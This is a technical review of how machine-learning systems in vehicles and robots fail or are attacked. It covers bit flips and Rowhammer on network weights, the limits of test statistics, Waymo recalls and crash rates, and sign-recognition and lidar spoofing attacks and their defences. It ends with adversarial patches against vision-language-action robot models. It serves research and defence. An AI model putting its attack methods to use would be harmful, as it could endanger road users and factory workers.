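| 32-bit floating point | Last fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| 16-bit floating point (5 exponent bits) | Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| 8-bit integer in steps of 1/128 | Top bit | −0.5 |

Most weights in a network lie between −1 and 1, so their top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it makes them enormous. The affected neuron then outweighs everything else in its layer. If its output is a huge negative number, the damage may be small, because many networks replace negative values with zero between layers. The neuron then outputs zero, and the rest can often compensate. A flip in an intermediate result disappears with the next image, but a flip in a stored weight stays until the computer reloads the model, which usually makes it more dangerous in a control loop.

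Researchers measure these effects by deliberately flipping bits and counting how often the output changes, a method called fault injection. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) used this method on four image classifiers running on simulated accelerators, the specialised chips that run neural networks. Flips in high-order bits caused nearly all the wrong classifications. Number formats with a much wider range than the network needed were more vulnerable, because a flip could produce a larger error. In two of the networks, early layers that rescaled their values also reduced errors before they reached the output.

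Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, flipped bits in the stored weights of 19 image classifiers. In most of them, flipping a single bit could remove over 90 percent of the accuracy. They estimated that 40 to 50 percent of all weights contain a bit that reduces accuracy by more than 10 percent when flipped. The share of random flips that are harmful is smaller, because only one bit in 32 is a top exponent bit and a random flip usually hits a less important one.

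Error-correcting memory commonly stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, which takes 12.5 percent more memory. This scheme corrects any single flipped bit and detects two, but it does not protect calculations inside the processor.

Range checks take less computation. Engineers record the largest values each layer produces in normal operation, and the software limits anything larger. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman tested this on eight networks in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2021). Resilience to faults improved by a factor of 3 to 50, with no loss of accuracy and very little extra computation. A range check would catch a value of 1.7 × 10³⁸, but it would miss a change from 0.5 to −0.5.

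The most thorough protection is to run the neural network on two chips and compare the results. This works well against hardware faults, because random bit flips seldom hit both copies in the same place, but it doesn't protect against a misread image. It also doubles the hardware and roughly doubles the power use. Shafique and colleagues point out that small devices at the edge of a computer network, such as smart sensors, often have too little memory and energy for demanding protections.

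### Bit flips caused by an attacker

An attacker can cause the same faults deliberately. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in closely packed rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows so often that it disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and flips bits there, even though it has no permission to write to them. Until recently, researchers had shown this only for the main memory used by ordinary processors.

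In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar extended the attack to a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large neural networks. They produced up to eight bit flips across four banks of memory on an NVIDIA A6000, despite defences built into the memory. SecurityWeek reported that a single flip was enough to reduce an image classifier's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent. The attacker needs to run an ordinary program on the same GPU as the victim, as can happen when cloud customers take turns on one chip.

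Which bits are flipped makes a large difference, even in number formats where no single flip can produce an enormous value. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, studied a classifier whose weights took up 93 million bits. Flipping 13 chosen bits reduced its accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 percent, while flipping 100 random bits reduced it by less than 1 percentage point. Tests with random faults are therefore a poor guide to how a model would withstand an attack.

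The evidence on GPUs was narrow at first. Hu, Brown and colleagues note in *GDDRHammer* that the 2025 work tested one GPU, produced eight bit flips and demonstrated only degraded predictions. The danger to a cyber-physical system also depends on who shares its hardware. A car's computer does not normally run strangers' programs, so the attacker would first have to break in. A plant that runs its models on rented GPUs is more exposed.

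SecurityWeek reported that Nvidia confirmed the findings and pointed customers to system-level error correction. According to Lin and colleagues, error correction slows trained models on the A6000 by up to 10 percent and takes up 6.25 percent of the memory. For a system with tight deadlines, engineers would have to check that the slower model still meets them.

### How much testing can prove

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The probability that it runs for *N* hours without a failure is *e*^(−*λN*). To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a failure-free test at 95 percent confidence, set this probability to 5 percent:

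*e*^(−*λN*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln(20)/*N* ≈ 3/*N*.

By the statistical rule of three, a thousand hours of testing without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below three per thousand hours. If one failure occurs in a test of *N* hours, the upper bound rises from 3/*N* to about 4.7/*N* failures per hour, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/*N*.

Civil aviation typically requires that catastrophic failures of an aircraft system happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. Driving day and night, one vehicle would need 342,000 years to reach that total, and a fleet of 4,488 vehicles, about the size of Waymo's in November 2026, would need 76 years.

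The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the test conditions match those in use, that the failure rate stays constant and that someone notices every failure. Drift violates at least the first two assumptions. Simulation can supply many more test hours, but it covers only the situations its designers included and may model some of those inaccurately.

Engineers can prove that some simpler parts are highly reliable by checking the design against a specification or testing each piece separately. Neither method works for a neural network that processes camera images, so the evidence for its reliability comes mostly from running it.

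### Software updates

Strictly speaking, test hours count only for the version tested. If the fleet of 4,488 vehicles receives a new model every 30 days, each version collects at most 3.2 million hours. Even with no failures, this shows only that the failure rate is probably below one per 1.1 million hours, a bound about a thousand times higher than the aviation target.

Developers can carry evidence over from the old version of a model if they can argue that the new one is no worse. They repeat old tests, run the new model in the background without letting it drive, and release it to a few vehicles first. These steps are good at finding large or frequent problems but can easily miss rare ones.

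Waymo's school bus recall shows how a software update can amount to a distribution shift inside a car's own software. Waymo's driving system had long included features that keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. This changed the predictions that the older features received. The system then sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while children might still have been crossing. The older features had not caused this problem before the update.

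The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while analysing a rise in such incidents. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule. By then its cars had received 12 citations for this behaviour, but there had been no collisions.

### Robotaxi recalls in 2025 and 2026

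Every car in a robotaxi fleet runs much the same software, so a recall usually covers thousands of vehicles at once. The figure of 3,067 vehicles in the school bus recall therefore mostly reflects the size of the fleet and is less informative than what happened after the repair.

Austin's school district told Waymo, in a letter that NHTSA later published, that the company's cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of those passes came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about its software updates. Some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received the correction. A delayed update cannot explain the incidents of 12 and 14 January 2026, which the NTSB, the US accident investigator, is examining.

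Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that the regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the correction was adequate. Most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. The problem therefore persisted, but the correction may still have reduced how often it occurred. The period after the repair was much longer than the period before it, and the incident rate can't be calculated without knowing how many school buses the vehicles encountered.

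The construction-zone problem also returned. In six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, cars drove past signs that closed a freeway ramp, and in May the seven cars drove between cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents, according to its NHTSA filing. It began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

Eight more incidents in closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None caused a collision or an injury. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Days later, it issued two more recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars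 that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Each appears to include the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

The later freeway incidents may have had different causes from the earlier ones, and the counts alone, without freeway mileage, don't show whether the June update reduced the incident rate. But an update and further driving were clearly not enough to show that the cars could handle closed lanes. The school bus case supports the same conclusion.

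### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Crash statistics give a much better picture of the same cars. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
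| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The comparison counts every crash in these categories, regardless of fault. It would include, for example, a January 2026 crash near a school in Santa Monica, in which a Waymo vehicle struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car. Waymo said the child had minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation.

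Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, and the published figures imply that they had three. Even allowing for the uncertainty in such a small number, the true rate is probably at least 85 percent below the human one. The reduction is smaller for some types of crash, such as front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, where the rate of injury crashes was 48 percent lower.

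The human figures come from police records and estimates of miles driven, for passenger vehicles on the types of road where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary between neighbourhoods. It also adjusts the human injury rate upwards, since people don't report an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. It doesn't make this adjustment to the figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

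Waymo chose the methods and has an interest in the result, but it has published the methods in peer-reviewed journals and provides the data for others to check. The comparison group is all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so the results do not show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. The comparison also does not adjust for time of day.

The recalls are compatible with the crash statistics because the school bus and construction-zone incidents caused no collisions and so do not appear in the crash figures. The comparison also excludes freeways, so a low crash rate on city streets is weak evidence of how the cars behave in a closed freeway lane.

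The statistics also combine all software versions. Waymo says that splitting the miles into smaller groups would make the results less certain, and it relies on separate tests to approve each release. Combining versions is reasonable for measuring the overall effect on road safety, but it can hide a bad update. If a release raised the rate of serious crashes tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1 per million miles, the fleet would still have a 37 percent chance of driving 10 million miles without one.

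Waymo says deaths have so far been too rare for a separate comparison. The US has somewhat more than one road death per 100 million vehicle miles. By the rule of three, showing a rate below one fatal crash per 100 million miles takes 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A single fatal crash raises the requirement to about 470 million miles.

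## Attacks on what vehicles see through cameras and lidar

The failures behind the robotaxi recalls involved no attacker, but an attacker could try to cause similar ones from the roadside. This does not require breaking into the car's computers, only changing what its sensors pick up. Attacks on cameras change how a surface looks, while attacks on lidar send light into the sensor or redirect the sensor's own light. A hiding attack makes a real object go undetected, and an appearing attack makes the system detect an object that is not there. One can be much harder than the other, and a defence against one often makes the other easier.

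### Adversarial examples and printed patterns

To make an adversarial example, an attacker keeps the change to the input small, or confines it to a small part of the image, and chooses the change that increases the model's error most. For a model *h* with loss function *l*, the standard formulation is:

maximise *l(h(x + δ), y)* subject to *‖δ‖ ≤ ε*.

Here *x* is the original image, *y* the correct answer, *δ* the change and *ε* the largest change allowed.

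A simple model that adds up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, shows why tiny changes can be enough to fool a model. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in a random direction typically moves the total by only 0.01. If the attacker matches the direction of each change to the sign of the pixel's weight, the total moves by 1, a hundred times as much. Neural networks are more complicated, but they also add up many small contributions. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can compute the changes on a substitute (surrogate) model and hope that they transfer to the target.

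A sticker on a real sign gives the attacker full control over a small area of the camera image, but that area never looks the same twice. If a camera's focal length equals 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide covers 150 pixels across at 5 metres and only 25 at 30 metres, so fine details of the pattern disappear. A slanted view squeezes the pattern, and sunlight shifts its colours. Attackers therefore optimise a printed pattern *p* for the average over many simulated conditions *t*:

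maximise *E_t[l(h(t(x, p)), y)]*.

A pattern that works well on average can still fail at particular distances. In the best-known attack, from 2018, Eykholt and colleagues used stickers to hide a stop sign from an object detector. Wang, Xie and colleagues rebuilt that attack in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) and tested it outdoors with full knowledge of the detector. The stickers hid the sign in nearly every frame between 20 and 30 metres, but in only 10 percent of frames between 5 and 10 metres.

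### Four production cars

Researchers had tried most sign attacks only on openly available detectors. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars of model year 2023 or 2024, made by leading brands, and did not disclose which car was which. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs (one did both), which gave the team five functions to attack. They tried three published hiding attacks on each function and computed each attack on two surrogates, making 30 combinations. They drove past each sign three times at 5 miles per hour on the empty roof of a car park. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

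Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked:

| Hiding attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on production cars |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers from 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Attack from 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Attack from 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Average or total | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The two exceptions worked in all three runs. Both affected the stop-sign function of the same car, whose speed-limit function withstood every attack. According to its creators, the 2022 attack had fooled one unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in these tests.

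The two averages are not directly comparable. Earlier studies generally counted the share of video frames in which a detector missed the sign, while this test counted whole drives in which the car never reacted to it. Three runs also leave a lot of uncertainty. At 95 percent confidence, three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37 percent, and three failures with one as high as 63 percent. The test is good evidence that these attacks do not generally work on cars, but much weaker evidence about any single combination.

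### How a car's memory for signs affects an attack

Wang and colleagues suspect that how cars handle a sign after detecting it is part of the explanation. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds, whereas an ordinary tracker drops an object after about three seconds. These cars store a sign's type and location until they have passed it.

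A hiding attack on such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because a single detection is enough for the car to remember it. An appearing attack has to succeed only once. If there are *m* independent moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability *f*, then

*P(hiding) = fᵐ* and *P(appearing) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ*.

If each attack has an independent 50 percent chance of working at each of five moments, a hiding attack that must work at all five succeeds about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵), while an appearing attack that must work at least once succeeds about 97 percent of the time. A score based on the average frame would rate both at 50 percent.

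Such scores can even rank attacks in the wrong order. The 2019 work's hiding attack looked about three times as effective as its appearing attack when tested frame by frame with full knowledge of the detector. Once Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, the hiding attack succeeded 45 percent of the time and the appearing attack 88 percent. The success rate of the 2018 stickers fell from 57 to 7 percent.

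The number of moments depends on speed. If a car can detect a sign from a distance *d*, drives at speed *v* and takes time *t* to store a detection, then *m = d/(vt)*. With a distance of 30 metres and a storage time of one second, there are about 13 moments at 5 miles per hour and about two at 30 miles per hour. An attack with an 80 percent chance of succeeding at each moment would hide the sign 5 percent of the time at 5 miles per hour and 61 percent of the time at 30. The slow driving on the car park roof may therefore have made the cars look more robust than they would be in traffic.

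The formulas probably exaggerate the difference between hiding and appearing, because the moments are not independent. The same sticker faces the same camera a second later, often in similar light. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, both attacks in the example would succeed half the time. The test suggests strong correlation, since each combination gave the same result in every run. Memory also can't fully explain why most attacks failed. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, while the car that two attacks fooled does remember signs.

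An appearing attack from November 2025 worked far better on production cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to create posters that look like graffiti or an advertisement to people but that a detector recognizes as a traffic sign. They drove two commercial cars past the posters ten times per scenario and made sure that no sign detected in one run carried over to the next. The attack succeeded in 97 percent of the passes. One car displayed a limit of 5 km/h and the other a warning of children crossing.

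This figure matches the 97 percent in the worked example only by coincidence, but the result is consistent with appearing attacks being easier. In tests with an ordinary detector, the false stop sign worked in 85 percent of frames in sunshine and 48 percent at night. Even at the night-time rate, it would have a 96 percent chance of working at least once in five independent moments. The posters may also be better than earlier patterns, so the result does not prove that memory makes the difference.

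The attack made a symbol appear on these cars' displays, but the test did not measure whether either car would have braked. In a simulator, a self-driving car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten runs. Earlier attacks never stopped it, mainly because the detector recognised their patterns only at close range. The posters are also more conspicuous than intended. Of 121 people, 21 percent mistook the image for a real sign, but only 41 percent thought it likely to appear in daily life.

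### Adding and removing lidar points

A lidar sends out a laser pulse and waits for the echo. If the echo returns after a time *t*, the distance is

*d = ct/2*,

where *c* is the speed of light. An echo after 100 nanoseconds therefore means an object 15 metres away. The sensor repeats this measurement in many directions and assembles the results into a point cloud.

According to *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), a basic lidar treats any light that arrives while its receiver is active as a legitimate echo. If an attacker's pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the sensor records a point 15 metres away, even on an empty road. To create a convincing object, the attacker has to know where the lidar is pointing and when it fires, and a timing error of one nanosecond moves a point by 15 centimetres. Removing an object requires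 less precision. The attacker floods the receiver with pulses so that the real echoes are lost among them, and the object's points disappear or turn into noise.

In early experiments, such as those in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), researchers could reliably inject only about 60 false points into the data of a Velodyne VLP-16, a lidar introduced in 2016. Later equipment could inject thousands. But many newer sensors do not fire in a fixed sequence as the VLP-16 does. Timing randomisation varies the moment of each shot, so the attacker no longer knows which delay produces which distance. Pulse fingerprinting marks the lidar's own light, probably through the interval between two pulses, and the sensor discards echoes that lack the mark. Manufacturers introduced both features mainly to stop lidars from interfering with one another. *LiDAR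 Spoofing Meets the New Gen* covered nine lidars and found that earlier work's assumption of precise control did not hold for the eight newer ones.

Flooding still worked against timing randomisation, but fingerprinting greatly weakened the attack. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) overcame fingerprinting too. If a sensor recognises its own light by a single interval between pulses, foreign pulses will sometimes match that interval by chance, and a match becomes more likely as the number of pulses increases. The team's device concentrated its pulses while the lidar was scanning the area they wanted to hide. On three commercial lidars, it removed over 96 percent of the points in a window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high.

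The team also attacked a car driving at 60 km/h, with equipment that could aim from 110 metres away. Simple flooding succeeded at least 96 percent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is its braking distance at that speed. The new method succeeded every time until 40 metres. In a separate test at 5 km/h with a first-generation lidar, a vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove into a mock car that its lidar no longer detected. Sato and colleagues have therefore shown that an attack can hide objects from the lidar of a fast-moving car and that hiding an object can cause a crash, but they have not shown both together with a modern sensor.

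More elaborate fingerprints would be harder to match by chance, but they need more pulses, and eye safety limits how much laser power a sensor may emit. Using more of that power for authentication also shortens the lidar's range. The chip design in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* chooses random parameters for each shot, so that even an attacker who knows the design can't predict them.

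Fingerprints offer little protection against mirrors, because the light that returns is the lidar's own. The sensor calculates positions as if light always travelled in a straight line. If a mirror 10 metres away redirects the beam to an object 5 metres from the mirror, the lidar records a point 15 metres straight ahead. If the mirror deflects the beam into the sky, no echo returns and the lidar misses whatever is behind the mirror. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used mirrors costing about 60 dollars in total to cause false emergency braking in a vehicle running Autoware.

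### Misleading a vehicle about its own position

Many vehicles also use lidar to work out where they are. Their software finds the shift and rotation that best align the current scan with a map or with earlier scans, a method called scan matching. This method tolerates a few wrong points as long as the rest of the scan fixes the position. On a road between two long, smooth walls, however, the walls fix the vehicle's position across the road but not along it. Its position along the road then depends on a few other features, such as a parked van.

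The mathematics of scan matching shows where such weak spots are. If *Jᵢ* describes how the mismatch at point *i* changes when the estimated position changes, the matrix

*H = Σᵢ JᵢᵀJᵢ*

collects the constraints from all points. Its smallest eigenvalue measures how firmly the scan fixes the position in the weakest direction. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, used this to score locations along a route. A location is vulnerable if the points that matter most lie close together, within the roughly 80 degrees that one attack device can disturb. In their simulations, removing points from a well-chosen location caused an average position error of 14.1 metres, compared with 1.1 metres from a random one.

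They then attacked three common positioning programs on a real ground vehicle. The errors ranged from 2.8 to 8.4 metres, depending on the program and the type of attack. An error of 0.29 metres is enough for a car to touch the lane line on a local road, and 0.74 metres is enough on a motorway. The vehicle located itself by lidar alone, and the researchers had limited the sensor's range to 50 metres, both of which favoured the attack. In simulation, most errors stayed well below a metre where buildings surrounded the vehicle.

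A follow-up, *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), overcame much of that protection. It injected a false wall whose points all pull the match in the same direction, and moved the wall slightly between scans. Positioning software ignores points that jump too far from one scan to the next, so the movement was kept just below that limit. The attack counted as successful if it caused an error of at least 3 metres. In simulated drives through built-up surroundings, it succeeded 87.2 percent of the time, compared with 22.8 percent for a stationary false wall. In an indoor experiment with a VLP-16 lidar, the success rate was close to 100 percent, but Nagata and colleagues expect the method to work less well on lidars with timing randomisation or fingerprinting.

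The *SLAMSpoof* work had suggested adding inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation without looking at the surroundings. But two of the three programs that *D-SLAMSpoof* defeated already combine lidar with inertial data, so merging the two kinds of data was not enough. Nagata and colleagues' defence keeps them apart. It calculates the vehicle's movement from inertial data alone and compares the result with the lidar estimate:

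*D = w₁ × (difference in direction) + w₂ × (difference in speed)*.

If *D* exceeds a threshold, the vehicle discards the lidar position and relies on inertial data until the attack ends, then restarts scan matching. In simulation, the system detected 97 percent of the attacks, and 96 percent of its alarms were correct.

The vehicle can't rely on inertial data for long, though. An uncorrected acceleration error of 0.05 metres per second squared grows into a position error of 0.29 metres after 3.4 seconds and 2.5 metres after 10 seconds. Measuring wheel rotation as well slows this drift. The weights *w₁* and *w₂* also need tuning, which is difficult for routes the developers don't know in advance.

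### Why better lidar detectors can be easier to fool

In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) tested how nine object detectors respond to manipulated lidar data. They simulated two attacks on 195 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each. One added a false vehicle made of up to 1,000 points, and the other removed most or all points in the direction of a real vehicle. The table shows results for five of the detectors when the false vehicle had 1,000 points and a fixed place on the road, and when the removal attack deleted 90 percent of the points in a 60-degree sector.

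| Detector | Data it uses | Detects the false vehicle | Misses the real vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | One lidar scan | 32% | 77% |
| CenterPoint-4f | Four scans | 45% | 59% |
| LoGoNet | One scan and camera images | 37% | 68% |
| MSF-8f | Eight scans | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 scans | 50% | 50% |

Detectors with better scores on ordinary data tended to resist removal attacks better, but they more often detected vehicles that were not there. The two versions of CenterPoint provide the most controlled comparison because they differ mainly in how many scans they use. The extra scans helped the detector find a vehicle with few points left, but also made it more likely to detect a false one. The better-scoring detectors nearly lost their advantage against removal when the attack deleted every point in a 20-degree sector, which caused all nine detectors to miss the vehicle at least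 94 percent of the time.

The false vehicles barely change standard test scores. MSF-8f accepted more than half of them, but its average precision, the usual summary of a detector's accuracy, fell only from 74.4 to 74.1 percent. A developer who looked only at this score would probably not notice the problem.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness to a common training method. To give a detector more examples, developers copy the lidar points of vehicles and paste them into other scenes, sometimes in physically impossible places. A detector trained this way may learn to accept any cluster of points that looks like a vehicle, which is also what an attacker supplies. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Adding an early memory of which spaces were occupied made one detector better at resisting removal but mostly did not help it reject false vehicles. The attacks were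 also simulated, so tests with real lasers could change the ranking of the detectors.

### Training, certificates and filters

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence for image models. Guesmi and Shafique (2024), in *Navigating Threats*, describe it as training a model on known adversarial examples. In its usual form, every training step first looks for the worst allowed change and then adjusts the model's parameters *θ* to withstand it:

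minimise over *θ*: *E[max l(h_θ(x + δ), y)]*, with the maximum over all *‖δ‖ ≤ ε*.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In the experiments that made the method popular, Madry and colleagues (2018) used it on a network that classified small photographs. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.2 to 87.3 percent, and the network still classified only 45.8 percent of attacked images correctly. That could be a bad tradeoff for a car, which processes ordinary images on every trip and encounters attacks rarely, if ever. The training also covers only the kinds of change that developers include, so a network trained to withstand faint noise can still misclassify an object with a sticker on it.

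Certified robustness replaces experience with proof. In randomised smoothing, a common method, a classifier looks at many copies of an image with random noise added and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the winning answer has a probability of at least *p*, nobody can change the result with an alteration smaller than

*R = σΦ⁻¹(p)*,

where *Φ⁻¹* is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 84 percent, the certified radius *R* is about 0.5. On a large set of everyday photographs, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) reached 49 percent accuracy with a guarantee at this radius.

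Such a radius gives little assurance against stickers, because it limits the total change across the whole image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white in all three colour channels is a change of 1.73 (√3). A sticker that covers 2 percent of a 224 by 224 pixel image and changes each value by 0.5 produces a change of about 27, more than 50 times the certified radius. Patches have separate certificates, for which the software covers parts of the image and checks whether the answer stays the same. These certificates assume that the patch is limited in size and leaves enough of the real object visible, so they don't apply to a poster that imitates a whole sign.

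Filters are meant to remove the pattern before it reaches the model, or to detect it. Ma and colleagues tested several filters against their posters. Compression, blurring and added noise helped only when they were strong enough to also reduce the detector's normal accuracy. Among three programs that search for suspicious patches, the most effective reduced the attack's success rate to 44 percent, but the detector then recognised only 4 percent of genuine signs. With the least aggressive program, the detector still recognised 97 percent of genuine signs, but 83 percent of the attacks succeeded. Another program, which compares an image's meaning with the model's answer, caught posters without text but missed some with text.

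### Sensor fusion and consistency over time

How much sensor fusion helps against attacks depends on what the car does when only one sensor detects an obstacle. Suppose an attacker targets both the camera and the lidar, and each attack independently succeeds half the time. If the car brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, an attack that hides a real obstacle has to fool both sensors and succeeds 25 percent of the time, while an attack that fakes an obstacle has to fool only one and succeeds 75 percent of the time. If the car brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, hiding one succeeds 75 percent of the time and faking one succeeds 25 percent of the time.

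Fusion networks learn how to weigh the sensors instead of following such a rule, and they may learn to rely too heavily on lidar. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, when the attack removed all lidar points in a 20-degree sector, LoGoNet missed every target vehicle even though its camera images were intact.

Fusion helps less with traffic signs, because a lidar measures shapes and cannot easily check what is printed on a sign. Wang and colleagues looked at the websites and manuals of 13 car brands with sign recognition and, for 12 of them, found no evidence that the function used anything other than a camera. A detailed map could show whether a sign belongs at a certain place, but the car would need to know its position, and the check would miss temporary signs.

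Consistency over time works by the same logic as fusion. A car that remembers a sign after one detection resists hiding attacks, while one that waits for several detections resists weak appearing attacks. For five independent moments, the two rules compare as follows:

| Attack success at each moment | One detection is enough: hiding / appearing | Three of five needed: hiding / appearing |
|---|---|---|
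| 20% | 0.03% / 67% | 6% / 6% |
| 50% | 3% / 97% | 50% / 50% |
| 80% | 33% / over 99% | 94% / 94% |

Requiring three detections works well against weak attacks of both kinds but badly against strong ones. It also takes time. If each detection takes a second, a car at 30 miles per hour travels 40 metres before it has made three.

Using several scans does not in itself provide such a check. In the *ATLAS* tests, the detectors that used earlier scans still relied mostly on the latest one. The first manipulated scan in the removal attack raised CenterPoint-4f's failure rate from 0 to about 47 percent. The rate reached about 90 percent once all four scans were manipulated, then fell to about 15 percent with the first clean scan, although the other three were still manipulated. Giving earlier scans more weight would make a detector less likely to report false objects that appear suddenly, but it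 would also delay the car's reaction to a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

### From test sites to public roads

None of these studies documents a malicious attack of this kind on a car in public traffic. Wang and colleagues tested on an empty car park roof, and Sato and colleagues on a private road that they had to themselves. But the researchers were testing what is possible, not searching for real incidents, so the studies are weak evidence that none have occurred.

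An attack could also be hard to recognise afterwards. Investigators might find a sticker or a poster, but lidar lasers use infrared light that people can't see. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) notes that false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the point cloud alone. Its proposed method therefore uses the full light signal that the lidar receives, which most commercial sensors do not make available.

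## Attacks on robots whose movements a learned model chooses

Vision-language-action (VLA) models turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove" into robot movements. A single network handles most of what a self-driving car divides among separate stages for detection, tracking, prediction and planning. A manipulated image can therefore change the robot's movement directly, without first creating a false object that a later stage might reject.

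### From image and instruction to movement

At each step *t*, the model *π* computes

*A_t = π(I_t, l, q_t)*,

where *I_t* stands for the camera images, *l* for the instruction and *q_t* for the robot's measured joint positions, which some models leave out. The output *A_t* is one command or a short sequence of them. For one arm, a command typically consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. The robot carries out the first few commands, takes new images and queries the model again with the same instruction.

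OpenVLA, an open model used in many attack studies, picks each number from a fixed set of values, much as a language model picks the next word. π0, another open model, generates a whole sequence of continuous values at once. Developers often start from a public model like these and fine-tune it, or train it further, on demonstrations from their own robot.

No separate planner checks the model's commands against a list of detected objects, and limits on speed and force do not stop a slow, smooth movement to the wrong place.

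Factories have begun to use VLA models. Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics 2.5, its most capable VLA model, on 10 November 2026 (Daws, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for factory humanoids*). In Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, the model controls Apollo 2, Apptronik's humanoid robot, as it picks metal brackets from bins and sorts them into containers in the order the production line needs. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (Song, 2026) gives a success rate of 96 percent. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER, keeps track of the whole task. This might reveal that something has gone wrong, but it is not the same as checking each movement in advance.

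The trial is a proof of concept, and the companies have not published the number of attempts. If the robot succeeded 24 times out of 25, its true success rate could be from 80 to almost 100 percent. With 960 successes out of 1,000, the range would be 95 to 97 percent. Boston Dynamics (2026) also plans to use Gemini Robotics models in its Atlas humanoids, starting in the car industry. The attack experiments described here used open research models, so they do not measure how well Gemini Robotics would resist such attacks.

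### Why patches, text and small errors matter more

An attack on a sign detector aims for a wrong label or a missed sign. An attack on a VLA model can aim at the movement itself, by choosing a patch that maximises

*E‖a − a_adv‖²*,

the average squared difference between the normal command *a* and the command under attack *a_adv*. The attacker can also choose a target command and minimise the distance to it.

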